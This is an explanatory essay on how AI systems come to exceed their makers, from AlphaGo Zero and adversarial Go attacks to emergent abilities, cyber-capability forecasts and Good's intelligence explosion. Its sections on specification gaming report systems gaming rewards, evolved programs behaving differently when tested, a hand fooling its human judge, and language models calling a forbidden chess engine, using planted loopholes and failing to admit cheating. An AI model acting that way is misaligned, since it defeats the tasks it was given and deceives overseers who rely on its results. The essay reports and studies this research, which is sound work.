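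Self-play needs a game that a computer can play millions of times and that has a clear result. Self-play can also leave odd gaps in a program's skill. AlphaGo Zero learned the "ladder", a capturing sequence that can run across the whole board, much later in training than other ideas, although it is among the first things human beginners learn.

### Imitation

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, say the program is strong because it is no longer "constrained by the limits of human knowledge". An experiment by Silver and colleagues gives some evidence that human games were a constraint. They trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it within 24 hours of starting to train.

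An imitator can nevertheless do better than the people it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, define transcendence as a case where a model trained on data from several experts outperforms the best of them:

R(model) > max R(expert i).

R is the average reward over a set of test positions. In chess, the reward could be the chance of winning after the chosen move.

A perfect imitator doesn't meet this definition. Suppose each expert is equally likely to have supplied the move for any position. A model with unlimited data then learns the average of their move probabilities. If it picks moves with those probabilities, its reward is the average of theirs, which cannot be higher than the best expert's.

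The model can do better if it picks the likelier moves more often than the experts did. A setting called temperature, τ, controls this, usually by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. If a model gives one move a probability of 60% and another 40%, it plays the first move 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% at 0.5, and 98% at 0.1. Near zero, it almost always plays the move with the most support, which is effectively a vote among the experts.

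Voting helps because people make different mistakes. Suppose that three players each choose the right one of two moves 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, although no individual does better than 60%. With five such players, the figure rises to 68.3%. A model that copied the players' moves in their original proportions would be right only 60% of the time.

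The benefit disappears if the players always make the same mistakes, because the majority is then right 60% of the time, just as each player is. Voting can even make the results worse. Suppose all three players are right in the same 40% of positions, and in the rest only one is right while the other two make the same mistake. If each player is the one who is right equally often, each is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only 40% of the time.

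Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on about a billion games from the website Lichess. They trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, and gave them only the text of the games, with no rules and no picture of the board. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish at three levels of strength. With the sampling temperature close to zero, the models trained on players up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

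The improvement came mainly from a few positions where a bad move would have greatly reduced the chance of winning. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to almost 0 raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, and raised the share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the explanation that weak players often choose sensible moves but occasionally blunder in different ways, so the vote removes many of the blunders.

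To explain why the third model failed, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. They found that moves in the stronger players' games were less varied, but they could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle game. They also caution that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

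Real experts often share misconceptions. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using facts about fictional people and places. They trained a language model on text written by simulated experts, each of whom knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest.

When the experts' false beliefs were independent, 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts produced a model with over 80% accuracy. An expert who is wrong most of the time can still help the vote, because the errors are spread across many possible wrong answers.

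When experts share misconceptions, a model can still surpass them if each expert writes mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. In the example of the three players, the majority would no longer mislead the model if the player who is right in a given kind of position also supplied most of the games containing it. With enough specialists who kept closely to their subjects, the model came close to perfect accuracy, even though each specialist knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

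The third case is harder because no single expert knows the answer. One expert might know which town a writer was born in, and another which country that town is in. The model has to combine the two facts to name the writer's country of birth. It answered 34% of such questions correctly, and over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. A simple shortcut based on which names often occur together got 20%. So an imitator can give some answers that none of its sources could, but this model did that much less reliably than it corrected their individual errors. Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme does not cover the discovery of entirely new skills.

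### How much people can learn from the programs

A chess player can follow a line that a search program found and see why it wins. Learning why AlphaZero's network rates one position higher than another is much harder, because the network contains millions of weights and none of them is labeled with a concept like "king safety".

*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) argued that the professionals who commented on the match with Lee Sedol could not tell who was ahead. AlphaGo maximized its chance of winning, whether by half a point or by 50, so it did not need to build the visible lead that people expect from a stronger player. Yudkowsky suspected that Lee's chances were steadily shrinking in positions that looked even. He concluded that if a person thinks one move is best and AlphaGo plays another, the person is probably wrong.

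AlphaGo then lost the fourth game after playing some moves that really were bad. Yudkowsky added a note saying that this partly invalidated his argument and that the program was probably "superhuman with bugs". He still thought the argument held for chess, where programs had been far stronger than people for years.

Some of AlphaZero's knowledge can be taught to people. In *PNAS* in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues described a method for finding concepts in its network that people might not know. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished the sequences of moves it chose from worse ones. They kept a pattern only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, and if a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples. Four leading chess grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's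 answers, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

With only four players, the study cannot show how large the effect is or whether it lasts. The selection also favored ideas that were easy to teach. But the study shows that AlphaZero had learned things about chess that some of the world's best players had not, and that people can learn at least some of them from it.

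### How superhuman Go programs still lose

In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed that people could still find flaws in the stronger Go programs that followed AlphaGo, which many people had assumed was no longer possible. They trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a free Go program that learned mainly by self-play. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo plays far better than any person, even though human amateurs could beat the attacking program fairly easily.

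The attacking program's main trick is to let KataGo form a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surround the ring. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it can no longer be saved. The trick is simple enough for a person to learn. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top Go program without help from a computer.

A plausible explanation is that KataGo trained mostly against copies of itself, which rarely created such rings, so it got little practice handling them. Its rating reflects how well it plays in the positions that normally arise, but an opponent looking for a weakness can steer the game toward unusual ones.

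Tom Tseng, Wang, Gleave and colleagues later tested whether this weakness could be fixed. They trained KataGo on positions that contained the trick, trained it against successive new attackers, and tried a different kind of network. Some of these defenses stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with other versions of the same trick. This suggests that the weakness is more than an isolated bug like the one in Chinook, which the team could correct once somebody had found it. At least in Go, the result also counts against Yudkowsky's rule that a person who disagrees with such a program is probably wrong.

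### What it means to surpass the makers

These programs show that a maker's skill does not limit what a program can do. The knowledge the maker lacks can come from calculation, practice, or many people who each know a little. But in each case the makers were trying to produce a player stronger than themselves or their sources, so they intended the program's success.

The skill was also confined to the game. AlphaZero's method is general, and *Learning to Play* credits it as the first to be both general and strong, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. The network that beat Stockfish cannot play Go or do anything else outside chess. A match result cannot show whether this kind of skill has any bearing on danger.

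## Things game-playing systems did that nobody had planned

The programs that won the checkers title, beat Kasparov, and beat Lee Sedol did what their makers hoped, but other game-playing systems have earned high scores in ways their makers did not want. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term in its title as behavior that satisfies "the literal specification of an objective" without achieving the intended outcome.

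### How a score comes apart from its purpose

Designers usually can't give a program the goal they have in mind, so they substitute a number that a computer can calculate, such as the score in a game. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions, receives this number as a reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to turn the red block upside down, which raises the bottom face without any stacking.

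An invented boat race shows why better programs can make this problem worse. The designers want the boat to finish quickly, but they reward it with 10 points for every target it hits in two minutes. The course has 40 targets. A lagoon beside the course has three more, which reappear after each hit, and a boat can circle through them 16 times in two minutes.

| Strategy | Targets hit | Score | Finishes the race? |
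|---|---|---|---|
| Head straight for the line | 10 | 100 | Yes, very fast |
| Follow the course and hit every target | 40 | 400 | Yes, a little later |
| Circle in the lagoon | 48 | 480 | No |

A program that has found only the first two strategies picks the second, and the designers are fairly content, but one that explores further finds the lagoon and never finishes. The reward was wrong from the start, but nobody noticed while the program was too weak to find the strategy that exposed the mistake.

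More optimization doesn't cause this damage when the reward matches what the designers want. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's Move 37 surprised the experts and was pivotal in winning the game, which was what its designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped block on a single spectrum of unexpected solutions, and they admit that they have no objective way to separate the good ones from the bad.

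### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing.

The program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than any boat could score by completing the course normally.

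The program steering the boat was no more capable than its designers intended, since they wanted a skillful player. The fault was in the objective. OpenAI had set the program up to pursue points, which were not what OpenAI cared about. This was a harmless version of the failure Wiener described, in which a war machine wins on points at the cost of the country.

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles. That is plausible for a boat that is visibly on fire, but human judges can be fooled. In another experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so the person judging it thought it had succeeded.

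### The program that crashed its opponents

Digital evolution is another way to optimize a score. The computer makes many candidate programs, keeps those that score best, and copies them with random changes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of what such programs did and compares the results to stories in which a genie grants a request literally.

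One account comes from a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997. The students wrote programs for a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. Most of the programs searched ahead in the usual way, but one was a neural network produced by an evolutionary algorithm. The network could choose squares extremely far away, and the algorithm favored networks that did so immediately, because they won many games. The opposing programs expanded their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

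The network's objective was to win, as its designer intended, and it needed no unusual skill at tic-tac-toe. Its use of distant squares was unplanned but arguably within the rules, since the board was infinite. The network received only the board position as input, so it had no information about its opponents' memory. A program can therefore sabotage an opponent without anything resembling a plan to do so.

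An evolved program also found a flaw in the Atari game Q*bert that nobody had noticed in decades of play. After the program completed the first level in a particular sequence, the game did not advance and kept awarding points. The best known score rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions because they were striking, so the collection cannot show how often such surprises happen. Some of the surprises were welcome. One team asked for ways a simulated six-legged robot could walk with its feet touching the ground for various fractions of the time, and expected no solution for zero. The robot met that request too, by flipping over and walking on its elbows.

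### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes agents that OpenAI trained by self-play in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Teams of one to three played in an area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The hiders got 1 point at each step if the seekers could see none of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. No agent was rewarded for touching a box or a ramp.

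Each team's new strategy gave the other team a reason to find an answer to it.

| Stage | What the agents learned | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early training |
| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock the boxes in place | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million |
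| 5 | Seekers "surf" to the fort on top of a box | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock every box before they build | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. By then the hiders had apparently taken away the only tool the seekers could use. But the seekers learned to bring a box to the locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and ride it to the fort. The simulation let agents move themselves even when they were off the ground, so an agent standing on a box could grip it and carry it along. In its post about the experiment, OpenAI wrote of strategies that "we did not know our environment supported".

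In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, seekers learned to "surf" to the hiders by riding on top of boxes. Surfing served the objective the designers intended, since it helped seekers find the hiders, but the designers had not foreseen it, and it depended on a flaw in the simulated physics. The agents exploited other flaws too, and some hiders left the play area behind a shield of boxes.

The ability was also narrower than it looks in the videos of fort-building. Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents five new tasks in the same simulated world. The agents learned three of them faster than untrained networks did and ended up performing better on them. Another task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. Although the agents had built forts in millions of games, they learned this task slightly more slowly than untrained networks did.

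### Language models told to win at chess

The boat and the tic-tac-toe network could not be told what their designers wanted, whereas a large language model can read its instructions. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues reported that some reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they act, tampered with the game when told to beat a much stronger chess engine. Researchers ran several related tests with different set-ups in 2026.

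*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reran a chess test by Valentine whose prompt asks the model to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cheated in 90% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. When the researchers changed one sentence of the prompt to ask for a demonstration of "chess ability with other players", the rates fell to 15% and 0%.

The first prompt is unclear about whether using an engine is allowed, and Phan and colleagues criticize the original test for this. Someone told to beat the best chess algorithms might reasonably conclude that it is. Much of the 90% may therefore reflect a different reading of the task, although Astra still cheated in some runs under the clearer wording.

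Their own benchmark is meant to remove the ambiguity. In its board-game tasks, a model plays chess or Go against another model from a favorable position, so it has a fair chance of winning honestly. A configuration file contains the address of a game engine, and a run counts as cheating if the model calls that engine. Claude Opus 5.5 never called it, while Claude Fable 5.1 did in 2% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 25%, GPT-6 Sol in 82%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 93% and Grok 4.7 in all of them.

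A small private pilot, echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, found that GPT-6 Astra used its opponent's engine in 3 of 10 games. In another 10 games, the prompt began with a 95-word agreement about honesty that never mentioned engines, and the model never used the opponent's engine and lost every game. The samples are too small to establish much, since all three cheating games would fall in the group without the agreement about 11% of the time even if the agreement had no effect.

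Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested 12 models on 21 text games with planted loopholes, such as a hidden file containing the answer or a way to insert text into the opponent's instructions. The models used a loophole in 17.2% of runs on average, where each run was a series of three games. Opening the hidden file counted as using a loophole, whatever the model did next. In separate experiments with five of the models, the models used loopholes more often when the game was harder. Forbidding it lowered the rate, but not to zero. Telling the models that they would be replaced if they lost made little difference, though the Claude and Gemini models used loopholes slightly less.

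In the chess tests, the models exceeded their designers' intent by calling an engine over a network, which was out of scope in a task meant to measure their own play. The ability itself was intended, because developers train models to use tools this way, and winning was the objective the models had been given. Whether such conduct shows an intent of the model's own is a separate question, but ignorance of the rule does not always explain it. In a protein-design task from the same benchmark, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's designs and opened the file in its next step.

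### Whether these are only design errors

One reply is that all these cases are design errors and have nothing to do with growing capability. Krakovna and colleagues blame specification gaming on a misstated task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. That explanation fits the boat race, where a different scoring rule would have solved the problem, and the tic-tac-toe tournament, where the losing programs should have limited their memory use.

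But a design error does no harm until a program is good enough to find it. The flaw behind box surfing was in the hide-and-seek simulation from the start but made no difference for hundreds of millions of games. When OpenAI trained agents on much smaller batches of experience, they did not even learn to defend against ramps in the time allowed. The simulation had the same flaw, but those agents had not progressed far enough for it to matter.

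Correcting the errors can also be harder than it sounds. Lehman and colleagues describe physicists who worked with William Punch to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The evolutionary algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists asked why it had broken the laws of physics, and Punch's team answered, "Why did your physics model not catch that edge condition?" The physicists corrected the model, but the algorithm found another flaw in it, and they ended the collaboration.

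In another case, Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognize the test and stop copying during it. When he varied the test so they could not recognize it, they evolved to only sometimes do the tasks that sped up their copying, which let some of them pass, and he needed a third method to stop them.

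The reply that such behavior is a design error is weaker for language models. Phan and colleagues wrote their tasks to make clear that they expected honest work, and adding "Don't cheat!" reduced cheating but did not end it. Someone could still blame the training that made the models behave this way. But if every unwanted result counts as a design error, the reply is true by definition and cannot help predict which systems will misbehave.

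Researchers disagree about how much capability contributes. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which adapts simple grid games for language models, concludes that the problem is a structural consequence of capable models optimizing a stand-in for the intended goal. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) emphasizes training more. It gave five leading models cybersecurity puzzles with explicit rules, and they cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the more capable models did not cheat more often, but AISI warned that they could find unforeseen ways to cheat.

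The text games support the same conclusion as AISI's results. Among the 12 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won most often when it played honestly (58.3% of games) and Gemma 4 won least often (39.6%), yet Roth and colleagues caught them using loopholes at almost the same rate (9.5% and 9.0%). Both views can be partly right, since capability limits which loopholes a system can find and use, while training strongly affects how often it uses them.

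## Unplanned abilities in general-purpose AI models

The builders of a general-purpose model have no complete list of its skills, whereas the builders of a game program know which skill they want, even if the program finds an unwelcome way to score. A large language model can translate, write software and answer questions about law, and its developers often learn how well it does these things only by testing the finished model.

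### Why developers find abilities after training

A language model first learns to predict text. It reads a passage, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and then adjusts its weights so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Training reduces the loss

L = −log p,

where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If p rises from 25% to 50%, the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69.

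The model learns translation and arithmetic because they make prediction easier, though nothing in this formula refers to them. A model that can multiply is better at guessing what follows "37 × 24 =". Translation, summarizing and question answering all appeared this way in OpenAI's GPT series, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). Developers then train a model further on tasks they choose, such as programming, so many of a current model's skills are deliberate. But training on one task can improve performance on others that nobody chose.

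Users can also invent tasks after training has ended. In few-shot prompting, a user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that training does not explicitly include these tasks, and that researchers probably do not know all the few-shot tasks a model can do.

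The loss is much easier to predict. Wei and colleagues cite curves that hold as scale increases more than ten-million-fold. However, the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a developer who forecasts it correctly may still not know whether the next model can do a particular task.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, while the version with 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) did far better.

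Even a model's developers could misjudge what a larger version would be able to do. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance on the same test without the major redesign they had proposed.

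Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a task has 10 steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. If one mistake ruins the answer, the model completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one step right | Average steps right out of 10 | Chance of getting all 10 right |
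|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

Suppose five models get 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of steps right on ten-step problems, with each error independent of the others. Their scores rise steadily if an examiner counts correct steps, but if only complete answers count, the first three models fail almost every time and the last two begin to succeed. A small test exaggerates the difference, because a model that gets 60% of steps right has about a 55% chance of failing all of 100 such problems, and would then appear to lack the ability altogether.

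Schaeffer and colleagues make the same point using model size. If the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, a model gets one token right with probability exp(−(N/c)^α), where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. The probability of getting L tokens right in a row is that probability raised to the power L. They acknowledge that this formula wrongly assumes errors on different tokens are independent, but it still produced curves much like the published ones.

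They then rescored GPT-3's answers to addition and multiplication problems by how many tokens someone would need to change to correct them, and the jumps became smooth slopes. When they used more test problems, even the smallest model did better than chance under the original all-or-nothing score. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave full marks if the model ranked the right option first and none otherwise.

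Wei and colleagues considered the scoring explanation in 2022 and called it incomplete, because jumps also appear in tasks where the model makes a single choice and has no chain of steps to get wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. With two options, a model gets no marks if it gives the right one a probability of 49%, but full marks at 51%. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models by the squared distance between the probability and the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

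This is good evidence that many published jumps did not reflect a sudden change inside the models. But all-or-nothing scores can still be the ones that matter for danger, because an intruder who completes only nine of the ten steps needed to take over a network has not taken it over. A smooth curve for the individual steps can give warning only if somebody knows the steps and measures them in time. Even then, it may not show when the full ability will appear. Wei and colleagues found that the loss on six emergent tasks improved in small models whose accuracy was still near chance, but they could not use this to predict the model size at which accuracy would rise.

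### Predicting what the next model can do

Later work has found both more irregularity than a smooth curve would suggest and better ways to forecast performance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that performance improved predictably as training loss fell on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or rose suddenly. A seemingly minor change of set-up could also alter the pattern. One multiple-choice test gave a clean trend in one study and an up-and-down curve in another. The paper reused other people's data, so any flaws the two studies share would affect its result too.

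Some of the irregularity comes from chance. Training starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models that learned addition and were then tested on longer numbers than those used in training. At many sizes, models that differed only in their seed fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly. A researcher who trains only one model of each size may therefore see performance rise smoothly or jump suddenly, depending on chance.

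In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of emergent capabilities inside Pythia, a family of small language models saved at many points during training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten models of each size, each trained from a different random seed. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of tokens. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. In the models that learned it, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved version and the next.

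The metric objection does not explain that leap, because the researchers measured a probability directly and the answer was a single token. The leap coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 components into the version saved just before the leap, that version recovered most of the later performance. So at least some abilities do appear suddenly during training. However, these models are tiny by current standards, and a leap during one model's training does not necessarily produce a jump between model sizes.

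Forecasting has meanwhile improved for tests that already exist. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, dealt with the problem that small models score near zero on hard tests and so provide no trend to extend. They gave the models hints, such as the first part of a worked solution, and found that accuracy rose smoothly as the hints grew. They then fitted a single curve to model size and hints together. Its central part is

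σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃),

where σ is the S-shaped curve that psychologists' test models use, C measures the size of the model or of its training, H is the amount of help, and the β's are constants estimated from the small models. To forecast a large model's unaided score, they put in its size and set H to zero.

In one experiment, a forecast based on small models trained with at most a thousandth of the large model's computation came within 3 percentage points of the large model's score of 25.9% on a test of school mathematics. The standard method missed by 13 points. Across several model families and three tests, hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

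The method needs worked solutions or a stronger model to supply the hints. It can only forecast scores on existing tests, so it cannot reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test. Forecasting performance on individual tasks also remains hard in general, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026).

### Abilities that a better set-up reveals

An ability can also go unnoticed in a model that people have used for months. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7% by adding the words "Let's think step by step", without changing the model's weights. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show what it can do.

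Small changes in set-up can matter so much partly because errors compound over long tasks. A model that gets each of 10 steps right 80% of the time completes the task in 10.7% of attempts. If it is given a tool for checking its work, so that it notices each failure and can retry that step once with the same 80% chance of success, it gets each step right 96% of the time and completes the task in 66.5% of attempts.

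More time to work can have a similar effect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its shorter cybersecurity tasks, partly to compare newer models with older ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this limit and a simple scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and keep working) make the models look weaker than they are. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate its usual measure of their ability. On longer tests, it allows 100 million tokens and expects performance to keep improving beyond that.

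A developer's tests before release can miss how a model behaves as well as what it is able to do. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting its staff use new models widely as agents, but IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Claude Mythos Preview's most worrying behavior appeared only after that review, during internal use.

### Forecasts and results in cybersecurity

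Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, is a good test of how well people can anticipate a general-purpose model's abilities. AISI had tracked how well such models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. For each model it estimated a time horizon, which is how long an expert would need for the tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

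In November 2025, the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months. Over a year, the time horizon would grow 2.8-fold at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

AISI did not present either trend as a forecast, and it is unsure whether the two models mark an isolated jump or a faster trend. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and both models completed nearly all of them, so the suite was barely hard enough to measure the models. The trend is steadier on the broader software tasks of METR, a research organization that also measures time horizons. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months on those tasks without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it.

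AISI also has a simulated attack on a company's network, called "The Last Ones", which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The average rose by a little over a third, while the share of attempts that completed the attack rose from zero to 30%. This is roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues' argument predicts, and it also shows why their objection is only limited reassurance. A later version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 it completed a second simulation that the earlier version had never finished.

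The simulated networks had no defenders, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

Anthropic (2026) described the model's scores on many tests as a striking leap over Opus 4.6's. Anthropic's researchers had no public tests hard enough to measure the model's skill at developing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to do something the system should forbid. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues later ran the model on harder tests in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026).

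| Test | What counts as success | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome | Running any code the attacker chooses | 21 | 0 for every other model on the same set-up |
| ExploitGym, 898 flaws in widely used software | Running forbidden code through the intended flaw within two hours | 157 | 15 for Claude Opus 4.6 |

Only one other model on the ExploitBench scoreboard ran code of the attacker's choosing. It did so for 2 of the 41 flaws and needed a proprietary scaffold. For another flaw, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that one of the benchmark's creators and a fellow expert had once discussed and quickly dismissed as too complex.

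ExploitBench also gives credit for 16 intermediate abilities. All the models could trigger the flaws, but only those since Opus 4.6 made any progress toward turning them into exploits. Such a scale might have given some warning of the jump, but researchers finished the benchmark only after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic and tested its models themselves, although ExploitBench's creators checked the results on that benchmark. Epoch AI's *are mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, an outside comparison of about fifteen tests, also found a major advance in exploit development. By some accounts, GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cybersecurity tests, which makes the advance look less exceptional.

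People also underestimated how fast other companies would catch up, at least on one test. Logan Graham of Anthropic expected rivals to release models with similar abilities in 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). By May, AISI had reported that GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same number as the first version of Mythos Preview it tested.

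According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model specifically on security tasks, and its security skills came from general training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. Outsiders cannot easily check this. Even without special training, the skills may not have surprised Anthropic, because finding a flaw in a program and working out how to exploit it require much the same knowledge as writing good code, and the company was testing for such abilities.

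It was therefore foreseeable that Mythos Preview would be able to hack, although its skill was above the institute's trend. The ability was also not clearly unwanted, since Anthropic gave selected organizations access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

### Whether growth could feed itself

All these forecasts assume that people do most of the work of improving AI. If AI systems took over that work, their abilities might grow much faster than past trends suggest. The statistician I. J. Good made an early version of this argument in 1962.

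In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good wrote that the saying that computers do only what people tell them was becoming less convincing, because programs sometimes found better proofs than their programmers would have. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the potential intelligence of a small lizard. With much more money, people could then match a human baby, and with a little more, the baby Newton. They could teach this machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, and guessed that it would happen in 1978.

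*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) argues that an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

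The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone, because a machine may be able to improve its successor even as each improvement becomes harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of a system's research ability takes 12 months, and the system works twice as fast after each doubling.

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for the first four doublings | What happens to growth |
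|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months | It accelerates |
| 2 times as much | 12 months each | It stays steady |
| 3 times as much | 12, 18, 27 and 40.5 months | It slows down |

In the first row, the times would add up to only 48 months however many doublings took place, so growth would explode until something outside the calculation stopped it. In the last row, the machines keep improving themselves forever, but more and more slowly. Supporters and critics of Good's argument in effect disagree about which row is closest to reality.

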